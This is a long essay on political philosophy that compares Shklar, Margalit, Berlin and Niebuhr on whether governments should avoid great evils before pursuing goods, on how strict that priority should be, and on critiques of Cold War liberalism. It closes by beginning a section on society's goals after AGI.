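Berlin, Shklar and Margalit all wanted governments to deal with great evils before pursuing great goods, and Niebuhr's willingness to settle for a tolerable order suggests a similar priority. None of them explained exactly how much good a government should give up to avoid an evil. The answer depends partly on why evils should come first.

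### Three reasons to start with evils

Margalit defined a decent society as one whose institutions do not humiliate people, rather than one whose institutions respect them. He gave a moral, a logical and a cognitive reason for this choice.

The moral reason for putting the worst first is that removing unbearable evils is far more urgent than creating goods. Margalit concluded from this that avoiding humiliation should matter more than showing respect. But something can be more urgent without being more important. A surgeon may stitch a bleeding hand before a heart operation planned for the afternoon, although the heart matters more. Margalit later claimed that preventing injustice is both urgent and important, so he needed an argument for each.

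One possible argument for importance is that goods cannot make up for evils. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering* quotes the nineteenth-century philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer, who thought his present well-being could not undo his earlier suffering. This seems too strong within a single life, since people willingly go through painful operations to walk again. It is more convincing when one person suffers the evil and others get the good. If the police torture one man and everyone else in the city gets cheaper bus fares as a result, the cheaper fares do not compensate him.

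Another explanation does not assume that bad things matter more than good ones. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, the philosopher Toby Ord rejects theories that give suffering special weight, but accepts that relieving it is often the most effective way to do good. For example, $1,000 can feed a starving family for months, while a comfortable family might spend it on a slightly better sofa. On this view, putting evils first is a rule of thumb that would stop applying in a rich country where the remaining evils were very expensive to remove and large benefits were still cheap.

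Margalit's logical reason is that people cannot achieve some things by aiming at them. Someone who decides to be spontaneous, for instance, can only pretend. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster called such things essentially by-products. Margalit suspected that respect is often one of them, because apart from conventional gestures such as a military salute, people show it mainly in how they do other things. A hospital can't create respect by ordering its doctors to be respectful, but it can forbid them to discuss a patient's tumour in a crowded lift. The difference isn't complete, though, because by Margalit's own account people can humiliate others unintentionally, so humiliation is sometimes a by-product too.

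The cognitive reason is that humiliation is easier to recognize than respect, just as illness is easier to diagnose than health. Margalit thought this was because an attack involves a clear confrontation between an attacker and a victim. That is true of a beating or an insult, but Lukes described harder cases. A medical school may select students by an unbiased procedure that still puts members of one group at a large disadvantage. Lukes observed that such cases normally have no identifiable victims, and they have no attacker either. Finding out whether the procedure humiliates the group would require statistics and an argument about what caused the disadvantage.

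### Whether people agree about great evils

Starting with evils also has a political rationale, since people who disagree about the good life may still agree about what to avoid. A profile of Shklar on the history site Bunk calls this a wager and adds that such agreement leaves room for many ways of living. Berlin held a similar view.

Suppose a Catholic, a Marxist and a libertarian inspect a police station where officers beat prisoners. The Catholic believes God made the prisoners in his image, the Marxist sees the police as servants of a ruling class, and the libertarian thinks people own their bodies. All three recommend ending the beatings. Then they learn that the city can afford to reform the police station or to prevent accidents at a factory where forty workers a year lose fingers, but not both. They now have to rank the two harms, and they may no longer agree.

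Shklar (1982) thought that most people might agree intuitively about right and wrong, but that they differ enormously in how they rank the virtues and vices, and she considered this disagreement far more significant. The agreement therefore supports treating cruelty as very bad, but it does not show that cruelty is worse than everything else.

People have also agreed on evils that few now fear. Most sixteenth-century Europeans considered heresy a great evil, and judges had people burned for it. Agreement against cruelty can break down too. In his foreword to the German edition of Margalit's book, the historian Fritz Stern recalls that Prussia was the first state to abolish torture in the eighteenth century, and that the Nazis later made torture a mark of their rule.

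### What people are defending

Michael Walzer, in *On Negative Politics* (1996), agreed with Shklar that people need protection from tyrants and secret police, but doubted that this could be the whole of anyone's politics. If people wanted only to stay alive, they would often do best to surrender or hide. When they resist instead, they are usually defending a way of life, including their families, property, religion and plans. These ways of life vary far more between countries than the threats to them do.

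These ways of life also take work. Walzer pointed out that many economists expected markets to appear in eastern Europe once governments stopped constraining business. They found fewer entrepreneurs than expected, because people have to learn to defer satisfaction and take risks. Similarly, getting rid of the secret police does not by itself give people projects of their own. Walzer found that Shklar also had positive aims. In *American Citizenship* (1991), she argued that Americans needed the vote and the chance to work for a living wage, because slavery had made both into marks of equal standing. She regarded this right to work as specific to the United States.

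Walzer shows that people who fight evils also care about goods, but this doesn't mean that the goods have equal priority. People have fire brigades because they value their houses, yet putting out a fire still comes before redecorating. His argument counts against a very strict priority, since people who gave up every good for a little more safety would eventually lose everything that safety was meant to protect.

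The political theorist Jonathan Allen took up the general question in "The Place of Negative Morality in Political Theory" (2001). A modest answer would be that knowing the great evils lets people reject some policies but not choose among the rest. A city that has stopped police brutality must still decide how much to spend on schools and museums, and a list of cruelties won't help it decide.

John Kekes raised a different problem for the priority in "Cruelty and Liberalism" (1996). Liberals want people to have wide freedom of action, and cruel people will use theirs to hurt others. A government that put cruelty first might therefore have to allow less freedom than liberals want. For example, it could put cameras in every kitchen to catch violent parents. Shklar would have feared the officials watching the screens, who would have enormous power over every family. This is a good answer if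 the officials would cause more cruelty than they prevented. But suppose liberals learned that the cameras reduced cruelty overall, even counting cruelty by officials, and still wanted them removed. They would then be valuing privacy for its own sake, and cruelty would not strictly come first.

### A choice between two policies

A hypothetical cabinet is deciding how to organize the government's records. Policy A combines police, tax and health files in one agency. A future leader could use these files against opponents, so the policy has a 1 percent chance of leading to tyranny. Otherwise, it yields 100 units of welfare. Policy B keeps the files separate. It has a 0.9 percent chance of leading to tyranny and otherwise yields 60 units.

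One minister gives lexical priority to avoiding tyranny. He picks B because he ranks any reduction in the risk above any gain in welfare. The ethics site Socrethics describes the same structure for suffering and happiness, where happiness counts only once suffering has completely gone. Because no policy makes tyranny impossible, this minister would consider welfare only when two policies carried exactly the same risk. He would even prefer a policy with a risk of 0.8999 percent and one unit of welfare to policy B, although nobody could estimate the risks precisely enough to tell them apart.

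A second minister calculates expected value by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. If tyranny is worth T units, where T is large and negative, policy A is worth 0.99 × 100 + 0.01T, or 99 + 0.01T. Policy B is worth 0.991 × 60 + 0.009T, or 59.46 + 0.009T. A is ahead by 39.54 + 0.001T, so she picks A unless T is below −39,540, which means tyranny would have to be more than about 395 times as bad as A's benefit is good.

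She can still give tyranny a very heavy weight. If each year of it counts as minus 1,000 units, she picks A when she expects a tyranny to last 39 years and B when she expects 40. The decision then depends on a number that nobody knows, which is uncomfortable. But refusing to name a number doesn't avoid the problem, because anyone who picks A to maximize expected value is treating tyranny as no worse than minus 39,540 units.

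A third minister accepts any policy with a risk of tyranny of up to 1 percent, then chooses among those policies by welfare alone. Both policies qualify, and he picks A. His rule is easy to follow, but under it he would have to reject a policy with a 1.01 percent risk and 10,000 units of welfare. The rule also gives no weight to reducing the risk from 1 percent to zero.

These small risks also add up. If the cabinet makes fifty decisions, each with an independent 1 percent chance of leading to tyranny, the chance that at least one does is almost 40 percent. To keep the total at 1 percent, the third minister would have to limit the risk of each decision to about 0.02 percent. Someone applying a threshold therefore has to decide whether it covers one policy, one government or a century.

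Thresholds for how badly people may live have a similar weakness. *The Doctrine of Sufficiency* (2005) discusses an uncharitable reading on which the only aim is to lift as many people as possible above the line. On that reading, if neither of two people can reach the line, it makes no difference that one dies painfully at ten and the other painlessly at twenty. A government that followed this rule would neglect its worst prison whenever it could not make that prison decent. Supporters of thresholds can avoid this by also caring about improvements below the line, but then they need a way to weigh those improvements.

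For uncertain risks, heavy weighting seems the best of the three because it lets large benefits count without treating tyranny as an ordinary harm. Lexical priority makes more sense for things a government does knowingly, because a minister who refuses to have a prisoner tortured in exchange for 40 units of welfare isn't relying on a difference between two uncertain estimates.

### How strict the four thinkers were

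In his lectures *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace*, Margalit (2006) contrasted two pictures of politics that help explain the difference between weighting and lexical priority. In the economic picture, people can exchange any good for another, so compromise is always possible. In the religious picture, some things are holy and nobody may bargain over them. He thought utilitarian morality followed the first picture and Kantian morality the second. He also thought people feel torn about compromise because both pictures influence them.

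Margalit comes closest to lexical priority. He allowed one exception to his ban on rotten compromises, to prevent much worse cruelty and humiliation, and called it "the only morally justified tradeoff". No amount of prosperity would justify such a compromise. Nor would a slight reduction in cruelty, which makes his rule stricter in that respect than the first minister's. But the rule only covers regimes in which cruelty and humiliation are systematic and permanent, so he also relied on a threshold to decide which compromises count as rotten. In *The Decent Society* he had made the weaker claim that evils are more urgent and more important than goods, which is compatible with giving evils heavy weight rather than strict priority.

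Shklar is harder to classify. She accepts no higher purpose as an excuse for cruelty, which suggests lexical priority. Her exception for preventing greater cruelties fits this, since it only compares cruelties with each other. But if the ban on cruelty must pass her test of helping the vast majority, it is hard to see how she could insist on it when it would leave most people much worse off. *Judith Shklar's Ethos of Skeptical Vigilance* (2025) connects her liberalism with the phrase "damage control", which also fits heavy weighting better, because controlling damage usually means accepting some losses to limit others. She was probably strict about the excuses officials may give for cruelty and more flexible about the design of institutions.

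Berlin generally favoured weighting, since he expected governments to keep adjusting the balance between goods. But he also said that the first public duty is to avoid extremes of suffering, which sounds like a threshold. The two fit together if governments must first keep people out of extreme suffering and then weigh everything else. His remarks about torture conflict, so it is unclear how firm he thought the threshold was.

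Niebuhr's position on saturation bombing suggests that he weighted evils heavily without putting numbers on them. He also thought the duty to improve a tolerable order continued after it was reached, though the term may sound like a threshold.

### The ruler with a painless weapon

The philosopher Karl Popper, whom Margalit cited for his moral reason, made a more general proposal in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He wanted to replace the utilitarian aim of the greatest happiness of the greatest number with the least avoidable suffering for all. He argued that suffering makes a direct appeal for help, but there is no similar call to increase the happiness of someone who is doing well anyway.

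R. N. Smart replied in "Negative Utilitarianism" (1958) by imagining a ruler with a weapon that can kill everyone instantly and painlessly. Using it would prevent all future human suffering, including suffering from illness, grief and violence, so a ruler whose only duty is to minimize suffering has to use it.

Not everyone who puts suffering first accepts such a simple rule. Knutsson and Vinding describe views that differ in how much priority they give suffering, and note that the main concern is usually severe suffering, not discomfort. But a ruler who gave happiness some weight might still use the weapon if he expected enough suffering.

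Magnus Vinding, in *Minimalist versions of objective list theories of wellbeing*, suggests that people who want to minimize bad things could count premature death as one of them. This makes using the weapon much worse, but doesn't rule it out if the ruler still tries to minimize a total. Suppose 8 billion people are alive and 50 million die prematurely each year. The weapon would cause 8 billion premature deaths at once and prevent 50 million every year afterwards. After 160 years it would have prevented as many as it caused, so a ruler who looked further ahead would use it.

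Shklar, Margalit and Berlin avoid this conclusion because they want to protect living people from power, rather than have governments minimize total suffering. A ruler who decided alone that everyone should die would be exercising an extreme form of arbitrary power. Popper had partly anticipated the problem. He listed the fight against tyranny alongside the reduction of suffering, and he wanted laws and institutions to protect people so that they would not have to rely on the benevolence of rulers.

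Shklar's definition of cruelty would not be enough to condemn the ruler, though, because a painless weapon that nobody knows about causes neither pain nor fear. She would have to appeal to the purpose of protecting people, which is to let adults make effective decisions about their own lives. The ruler ends all such decisions. This supports Walzer's claim that negative politics always defends something positive.

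A politics that protects living people must also protect future ones. A secret police force created today may torture someone in 2070 who has not yet been born. That person would be a real victim, and the people who created the force would be partly responsible. So the living owe future people institutions that cannot easily terrorize them, and the freedom to change those institutions. Margalit wrote that in moral life the long run is the span of a person's mature life. He mainly wanted to stop governments from sacrificing the living for a distant future, but by the same rule it is wrong to sign a peace treaty that would leave systematic cruelty in place for the signatories' grandchildren.

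It is less clear that anyone owes future people their existence. The Center for Reducing Suffering outlines the argument that failing to create something good has no real victim. If every couple freely decided to have no children, nobody would exercise arbitrary power over anyone. Anyone who still considered this a catastrophe would need a reason other than protecting living people, such as the value of the lives that could have followed.

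The forum post *Against Negative Utilitarianism* argues that it would be surprising if no good experience could ever outweigh a bad one. Brian Tomasik, who writes about suffering, replied that he found it less obvious that pleasure can outweigh a pinprick than that nobody should allow one person to be tortured in order to create a thousand extremely blissful people. Both judgments seem reasonable, and they are compatible because torture is much worse than a pinprick and the thousand people would lose nothing if nobody created them. Neither judgment supports giving lexical priority to every small pain.

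### When one evil prevents another

Even people who agree to put evils first may have to choose between them. In a hypothetical prison with 500 inmates, stronger inmates stab weaker ones 40 times a year to collect debts. The governor could reduce this to 10 by having guards strip-search every inmate for blades once a week. But many of the inmates would then have a sound reason to feel humiliated, especially those who had never carried a weapon.

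The governor could also limit the searches to inmates whom the guards reasonably suspect. That would mean 2,000 searches a year instead of 26,000, and 15 stabbings instead of 10. The first 2,000 searches prevent 25 stabbings, or one for every 80 searches. The other 24,000 prevent only five more, or one for every 4,800.

A governor who gave cruelty lexical priority over humiliation would search everyone. A bookseller's description of *The Decent Society* puts cruelty first, following Shklar, and humiliation "a close second", which suggests that enough humiliation could sometimes outweigh a cruelty. A governor who thought this might well choose the limited searches, because 4,800 humiliating searches are a lot to impose to prevent one stabbing, but he would find it hard to defend that judgment to the next inmate who was stabbed.

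Margalit's lectures do not give governments a fixed ranking of cruelty and humiliation. He called a compromise indecent if it contributes to treating people as non-human, and rotten if it also involves cruelty, so cruelty makes an indecent arrangement worse. But he also described cruelty as involving pain that people feel "as prisoners rather than as patients", because humiliation is part of it, so he did not treat the two as entirely separate evils.

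Shklar would also have asked how the guards might use their new power. A guard who can order any inmate to undress can use the searches to punish those who complain, and the governor's figures for stabbings would not show this. She would probably have wanted written reasons for each search and an outside inspector inmates could talk to privately. If some guards used the searches to frighten inmates, the governor would be comparing two kinds of cruelty.

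The prison might also buy body scanners that detect blades through clothing. If these cost $300,000 a year and worked as well as the searches, the governor would no longer have to choose between cruelty and humiliation. He would be choosing between preventing an evil and spending the money on something else, and someone who puts evils first has a strong reason to pay for the scanners. Governments that claim to face a tragic choice between two evils have sometimes just declined to pay for a way to avoid both.

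Some conflicts have no such solution. Walzer imagined a band of revolutionary terrorists attacking a society in which landlords rule peasants, or priests rule lay people. He thought outsiders should probably support the society's defenders even if they opposed the hierarchy, because "we have learned to fear terrorism more than hierarchy." He ruled out only revolutions that a vanguard forces on the ruled as well as the rulers. His ranking seems right for most such cases, but a peasant whose landlord beats her every harvest might reasonably fear him more than the terrorists.

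## Sin, hope and the charge of complacency

Shklar, Margalit and Berlin expect about as little from politics as Niebuhr did, but they explain its failures without God. Shklar disagrees with him most sharply, because she ranked the vices differently and knew that doing so broke with Christianity.

### Pride and cruelty

In *The Nature and Destiny of Man*, Niebuhr gave sin a religious side and a social side. An anxious person sins against God by putting himself at the centre of existence, which is God's place. He then commits injustice by subordinating other people's lives to his own. Cruelty comes late in this sequence. A factory owner who works his employees to exhaustion has wronged them, but in Niebuhr's view he did so because he first came to see the world as arranged around himself.

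Shklar did not look for a deeper offence behind the cruelty. In her view, the employees would have the same complaint against the owner even if he were humble and devout.

The two rankings match on the pride of the powerful. Shklar thought modesty was the cure for arrogance, and that no arrogance was more obnoxious than claiming to be God's deputy, charged with punishing his enemies. Niebuhr also considered this the worst form of pride, because a persecutor who claims to speak for God has taken God's place while appearing to serve him.

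Shklar and Niebuhr disagree about pride in the weak. Montaigne admired the Indian kings who refused to placate their Spanish conquerors, and Shklar called such defiance "the pride that saves." She thought it might leave a person isolated or even suicidal, but would not make anyone cruel. Niebuhr had less to offer such people, since a pastor who warns a beaten wife against pride is giving her bad advice. In 1960 the theologian Valerie Saiving objected that he and others had described the temptations of men, and that many women were more likely to go wrong through too little sense of self than too much.

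Niebuhr's partial answer was that people are equally sinners but not equally guilty, because guilt depends on the harm their sin does in the world, and the powerful can do more harm. A conqueror and the king he defeats may be equally self-centred, but the conqueror is guiltier because he has occupied the king's country.

Niebuhr's ranking is most useful after the weak have won. Suppose 300 tenants fight a landlord who harasses them, gain control of their building, and elect a committee of seven to assign the flats. Three years later, relatives of the committee members, who make up 5 percent of the waiting list, have received 40 percent of the flats that became vacant. Nobody has been cruel, and most members sincerely believe they rewarded the families who did the most in the struggle.

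Niebuhr would have expected something like this. The landlord falls short of Niebuhr's standard, but so do the tenants, who share the landlord's self-regard and now have some of his power. So does the lawyer who won their case, if she has begun to enjoy being a heroine.

Shklar would probably want the same remedies, such as published rules and an appeal, since the committee is now strong and the families on the list are weak. She also warned against idealizing victims, because most of them have simply been unlucky. But that explains only why the tenants started out no better than other people. Niebuhr can also explain why winning was dangerous for them. People who have suffered a real wrong easily take it as proof of their own virtue and then stop checking themselves.

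The landlord could abuse this doctrine during the struggle by telling the tenants that they are sinners too and should drop the case. Niebuhr's distinction between sin and guilt is a good reply, since the landlord is the one doing the harm. But people find it easier to remember that everyone is a sinner than to work out who is guiltier, and an editor who would rather not take sides will find it convenient to mention only the shared sin.

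### The fatalists of *After Utopia*

In her first book, *After Utopia*, Shklar (1957) traced political thought from the optimism of the Enlightenment to the despair of her own time, which she found in Romantic and Christian writers who had given up on politics. The book grew out of a doctoral thesis called "Fate and Futility".

The writers Shklar called Christian fatalists traced the disasters of the twentieth century to the loss of religious faith. They reasoned that if godlessness caused the concentration camps, elections, courts and welfare programmes can do little to prevent more of them. Only a general return to Christianity would help, and few of these writers expected one. In the last chapter, *The End of Radicalism*, Shklar objected that Christian fatalists oversimplified modern history to satisfy their own sense of outrage. The objection seems right, because a theory that attributes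 persecution to unbelief cannot easily explain the Inquisition.

The criticism applies less well to Niebuhr. A 2023 article in the magazine Providence claims that Shklar distrusted his work as a reactionary attempt to revive medieval Christendom. That description fits T. S. Eliot, who wanted a Christian society, much better than Niebuhr, who wanted strong unions and checks on everybody, including the churches. In *We Unhappy Few*, a review of the book, Fischer complained that Shklar had slighted other ideas merely because they were less fatalistic. Niebuhr's ideas were certainly less fatalistic than the ones she described.

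Shklar's definition of radicalism helps clarify Niebuhr's position. Hall reports that she meant the "belief that people can control and improve themselves and, collectively, their social environment," not a taste for violence. A fatalist has lost this belief. Niebuhr always believed that people could improve their social environment, but he was more doubtful that they could improve themselves, since he thought they carried their self-regard into every reform. Hall argues that Shklar's later liberalism of fear counts as radical by this definition. By then, however, she had come to share some of Niebuhr's doubt, having learned from Montesquieu that laws can improve while characters hardly change.

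### Atheists for Niebuhr

Niebuhr's politics attracted many people who did not share his faith, which annoyed some other secular thinkers. Morton White, who coined the mocking phrase "atheists for Niebuhr", worried that a revival of religious and obscurantist thinking was damaging liberalism's reputation. According to Modern Age, Sidney Hook had raised the same alarm about fifteen years earlier and had made Niebuhr the chief villain. Yet Hook also belonged to the secular circle around Niebuhr, and evidently thought him useful on politics despite being wrong about God.

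The political theorist Joshua Cherniss, in *A Tempered Liberalism* (2016), cites Niebuhr's remark that he did not claim to be a theologian, and notes that Niebuhr rejected Paul's and Augustine's accounts of original sin as too literal and deterministic. In *Man's Nature and His Communities* (1965), Niebuhr conceded that he had made a pedagogical mistake by challenging modern optimism with a doctrine that modern readers detested, though he still thought he had been right about the facts.

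Niebuhr's case for dividing power does not depend on belief in God. His standard of love is harder to keep without that belief, though much of it survives. An atheist can say that nobody's life matters more than anyone else's, so someone who makes himself the centre of the world is mistaken even if there is no God at the centre.

Forgiveness is harder to replace. Niebuhr asked people to act knowing that they would do wrong, and he thought they could bear this knowledge because God forgives. Someone who accepts everything Niebuhr says about human sin, but has no prospect of forgiveness, may give up on politics or start denying their own wrongdoing. Friends and fellow citizens can forgive some things, but the people a bomber killed cannot forgive him.

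The loss of God also changes what people can hope for. In *The Irony of American History* (1952), Niebuhr wrote, "Nothing that is worth doing can be achieved in our lifetime," and concluded that hope must save us. He meant partly that God would complete what people leave unfinished. An atheist can hope that later generations will continue the work, and that hope has sustained many reformers, but those generations may choose not to.

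Cherniss calls it a complicated question whether Niebuhr's politics can do without his theology. He puts more weight on Niebuhr's ethos, meaning the dispositions, temperament and perceptions that shape how a person acts. This ethos combined humility, moderation, scepticism, irony and self-restraint, and Niebuhr did not think that only Christians could have it. His models included Abraham Lincoln, who went from agnosticism to a rather fatalistic belief in God, and Fred Butzel, a largely secular Jewish civic leader in Detroit.

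In *Isaiah Berlin and Reinhold Niebuhr*, Cherniss (2019) finds much the same temper in Berlin. In his account, both men opposed complacency as firmly as militancy and kept questioning their own side. This temper leaves most questions about institutions and economics open, but it rules out trusting anyone with unchecked power.

Berlin and Niebuhr were both humble, but about different things. Suppose a health minister has money for only one of two hospitals and closes the one in the north. Berlin would want her to admit that the northern towns have lost something valuable, even if she decided correctly, but she could deeply regret that loss without ever questioning her own motives. Niebuhr would want her to ask whether she did decide correctly, and in particular whether it mattered to her that the north votes for the other party.

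It is also hard to rally people around a temper. Cherniss describes how the British Foreign Office asked Berlin in 1948 for a statement of liberal-democratic values. Berlin hesitated, then sent one with so many qualifications and ironic asides that an official protested. The official explained that many intelligent Europeans had turned to Marxism because it offered a plausible and authoritative creed, and that these people "do not want intellectual freedom."

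### What Cold War liberals gave up

Samuel Moyn, a historian at Yale, has a more serious complaint than the Foreign Office's. In *Liberalism Against Itself* (2023), he argues that Cold War liberals betrayed their own tradition. Earlier liberals had believed in progress and in a politics that would help people make the most of themselves. After seeing what Stalin did in the name of emancipation, the liberals of the 1940s and 1950s stopped promising it. Moyn, quoted in Providence, accuses them of "purging perfectionism and progressivism from liberalism's past." Their liberalism was mainly about protecting individuals from the state.

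Moyn counts Berlin, Popper and the literary critic Lionel Trilling among the Cold War liberals, and he calls Niebuhr their "Augustinian sage". He believes they created the intellectual potential for neoliberalism, the later movement for freer markets and a smaller state. When the Cold War ended in 1989, liberals had a chance to rethink their creed, but he thinks victory kept them from seeing their mistakes.

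Moyn draws on Shklar to support the charge of complacency, but he also brings it against her. In *After Utopia*, Shklar attacked liberals who blamed every political catastrophe on economic planning, and she called their view the liberalism of defeat. Moyn wrote the foreword to the book's 2020 paperback, but in a 2019 essay he maintained that the older Shklar "went on to incarnate" the complacent liberalism she had once criticized.

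Hall's article answers that essay. It cites Shklar's lecture on rights and shows that she never accepted the economist Friedrich Hayek's view that the results of a free market may be unlucky but cannot be unjust. In *The Faces of Injustice* she replied that it is unjust to stand by when one can relieve suffering, whatever caused it. She would have had no reason to say this if she had wanted only protection from the state.

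Hall also thinks that Shklar's critics on the left beg the question by assuming that a more collective politics would help the weak and then faulting her for not supporting it. She doubted such politics out of concern for the weak, because she expected the officials in charge to end up hurting them. Critics have to show that this fear is mistaken, not just call it timid. Hall adds that in Shklar's view, people who find protection from public cruelty too small an aim usually do not need that protection themselves.

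Katrina Forrester, a historian of political thought, had defended Shklar differently in *Hope and Memory in the Thought of Judith Shklar* (2011). She believed that readers had come to see Shklar as a Cold War liberal on the basis of one short, late essay. Forrester reread everything Shklar published from 1950 to 1992, including her work on utopias and on the uses of history, and found a thinker concerned with hope as well as memory. Shklar herself had suggested in 1989 that the liberalism of fear might belong to what Ralph Waldo Emerson called the party of memory rather than the party of hope.

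Memory can make people demanding, however. Shklar's claim that Americans need the vote and the chance to earn a living came from remembering what slavery had denied people. Recalling only that life used to be worse may well make people complacent, but they have a reason to doubt what the powerful call impossible now if they also remember what the powerful called impossible before.

Forrester later came close to Moyn's position. By 2019 she was describing the liberalism of fear as a politics of survival that had narrowed what liberals could attempt. Hall finds this change curious, but Forrester's two views are compatible if most of the hope is in Shklar's work outside the liberalism of fear. In that case, the best evidence against Forrester is Shklar's lecture on rights, in which Shklar restated the liberalism of fear and asked for less inequality of every kind.

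The replies to Moyn are mostly convincing about what these liberals believed. Cherniss points out that most Cold War liberals favoured a mixed economy. The chronology also helps to defend Shklar, at least, because her essay on the liberalism of fear appeared ten years after Margaret Thatcher took office and so can hardly have prepared the way for Thatcher.

Moyn's criticism is stronger when it concerns what these liberals wanted next. In a 1969 letter to Noam Chomsky, which Cherniss quotes, Berlin wrote that the movements one can respect are justified by their wish "to right an intolerable wrong," not by their maximal programmes. This is a good reason to have supported abolition or the early unions, but it gives much less guidance to a country that has ended its intolerable wrongs and still has large inequalities that most people can live with. Berlin would tell its government to keep repairing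 the balance, and a government can do that for decades without making the country any better.

### The prophets and the establishment

The writer in Providence accepts much of Moyn's criticism of the liberalism of fear but wants to exempt Niebuhr and the British historian Herbert Butterfield from it. The argument rests on the prophets of ancient Israel, who denounced kings and rich men in God's name. According to the article, Niebuhr learned from them to treat the relief of injustice as a spiritual duty while remaining realistic about sin. In a 1957 paper, Niebuhr wrote that Christians should ask of any system whether it will "contribute to justice in a concrete situation." Martin Luther King Jr. drew on Niebuhr's work and invited him to the 1965 march from Selma to Montgomery, which Niebuhr would have attended if not for a stroke.

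The article unfairly treats Shklar as a pessimist content with personal freedom. It also weakens its own case by insisting that readers can accept Niebuhr's social thought without being Christians. If they can, the duty to pursue justice does not depend on God's command, and a secular thinker could have that duty too.

Eugene McCarraher (2015), a historian and a Christian of the left, makes nearly the opposite case about Niebuhr in *Reinhold Niebuhr as Christian Critic*. He starts from the Serenity Prayer, in which Niebuhr asked for serenity to accept what he could not change, courage to change what he could, and wisdom to know the difference. He argues that Niebuhr, in judging the difference, increasingly took his idea of what could not change from the people who ran the country, and that his serenity then turned into resignation.

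Niebuhr's early writings make the change look large. In 1919 he mocked liberalism as a "philosophy of the middle-aged" that lacked the fervour to move the world. *Moral Man and Immoral Society* ends by asking for "a sublime madness in the soul", without which, he thought, nobody would fight entrenched power. He called perfect justice a "valuable illusion", and by an illusion he meant something that is not wholly true but ought to be, and that may become true if people do not doubt it. This definition makes the phrase less awkward, since a strike or a boycott can succeed partly because everyone in it expects the others to hold out. But Niebuhr did not think perfect justice was possible, so believing in it could bring people closer to it without ever making it true.

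By 1944 Niebuhr was writing that the professional class was relatively detached from the struggles between owners and workers. This is hard to reconcile with his own view that self-interest taints everyone's knowledge. As the younger Niebuhr would have pointed out, professionals have salaries, employers and reputations to protect.

Niebuhr's record on race is McCarraher's strongest evidence. In 1932, more than twenty years before the Montgomery bus boycott, Niebuhr recommended that Black Americans use nonviolent resistance. Yet when the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954, he thought the country was already on the way to resolving its racial divisions, and he sympathized with white parents in the South who feared for standards in integrated schools. After the boycott began, he urged King's movement to slow down. He conceded that it was unwise to advocate gradualism but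 thought it "morally wise to practice it." He did support King in 1965, but he came rather late to the position that Providence describes.

Niebuhr's premises did not require him to advise patience. King's "Letter from Birmingham Jail" (1963), the most famous attack on telling Black Americans to wait, drew on Niebuhr. King wrote that privileged groups seldom give up their privileges voluntarily because, as Niebuhr had said, groups tend to be more immoral than individuals. He concluded that only pressure would work. King applied Niebuhr's theory better than Niebuhr did, which suggests that Niebuhr's resigned attitude came from his judgment, perhaps from the company he kept, and not from his view of human nature.

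McCarraher also has a more theoretical objection. Christian realism asks nations to be humble, but Niebuhr believed that groups almost never are, so he seemed to be recommending something he knew nations would refuse. Niebuhr could answer that, within a country, he relied on other groups to restrain a proud one, as the union restrained the owners in the wage settlement. He had no such answer for international politics, because after 1945 the only power that could restrain the United States was the Soviet Union, which he did not want to see succeed. He could only appeal to American modesty.

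American officials could also turn Niebuhr's teaching about guilt to their advantage. McCarraher cites Niebuhr's biographer Richard Fox, who observed that Niebuhr helped them keep faith in themselves while they did what they considered necessary. If every responsible act leaves a person guilty, feeling guilty can start to seem like a sign of responsibility. Shklar had seen this danger in Montaigne, who asked princes at least to regret the atrocities they had to commit. She thought this amounted to giving up. She also asked how genuine the necessity was, which is the better question to put to an official who feels guilty, because rulers have usually called their worst acts necessary.

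Niebuhr did ask that question about Vietnam. McCarraher complains that he never explicitly called for American troops to withdraw, but Cherniss records that he considered the military methods both evil in themselves and useless for their purpose.

McCarraher's hero is A. J. Muste, a minister and pacifist who spent decades arguing with Niebuhr. Niebuhr had written that the law of love stands "on the edge of history, not in history." Muste answered that people could live by love now, without waiting for the end of time, and that nonviolence was therefore practical. He admitted that nonviolence might fail and that people who tried it might die, but he thought the same was true of using weapons.

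Their dispute is partly about evidence. Nonviolent movements, including King's, have won victories that a strict reading of Niebuhr would not predict, although King also used the pressure of boycotts and federal courts. No pacifist has explained how love would have stopped Hitler's armies in 1940. Niebuhr wanted pacifists to keep speaking so that those who fought would not become callous to the horror of war. This is a generous idea, but it is also convenient for governments, because pacifists can object without stopping the bombing.

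### Why a tolerable order should keep improving

Suppose 900 people in one region are waiting for a new hip, and the average wait is eight months. The list is fair, the staff are polite, and nobody profits from the delay. Then a neighbouring region finds that it can cut the wait to three months at no extra cost by sharing operating rooms between hospitals.

If the managers of the first region carry on as before, they are not being cruel or humiliating anyone. Margalit could criticize them only by appealing to justice instead of decency. Berlin's pluralism gives no reason to oppose the change, since nothing would be lost by it, but it also gives no reason to make it, though his humanism gives a weak one.

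Shklar's account of injustice explains more, because it shows why an order that was tolerable last year may not be acceptable this year. While nobody knew how to shorten the wait, the patients' pain was a misfortune. Once the managers learn of the new method, the five extra months become an injustice, and the patients can say so. On her view, the managers should begin by asking the people on the list.

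But somebody in the neighbouring region had to look for the method before anyone knew it existed. At that point the long wait was still a misfortune, so the managers had done nothing unjust in Shklar's sense. She could reply that not looking is passively unjust. This is reasonable, but then she is asking people to care about strangers' pain before anybody can accuse them of neglect, and she has not said how much care is enough. Her demand would then be very similar to Niebuhr's standard of love, but without its basis in God.

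Niebuhr's position therefore best explains why a tolerable order should keep improving. He compared such an order with what people would do if they valued others as much as themselves, and by that standard an eight-month wait was always too long and a three-month wait still is. A person can accept this standard without accepting his theology, though it doesn't determine which patients the managers should call first. Niebuhr would also expect the managers who cut the wait to three months to argue, in a few years, that nobody could reasonably ask for two.

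## Whether avoiding the worst is enough after AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, could change economies and governments faster than people can agree on what they want from it, so some philosophers have begun to set goals for society after AGI. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive.

In March 2025, the philosopher William MacAskill told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that he took the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years quite seriously. Much of his work since then counts against aims as modest as those of Shklar, Margalit and Berlin. He thinks a society could eliminate every obvious evil and still miss out on most of the value its future could have had.

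### A utopia with a hidden flaw

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) describe a future they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live happily and may do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. Shklar and Margalit would find hardly any of the evils they wrote about in this future.

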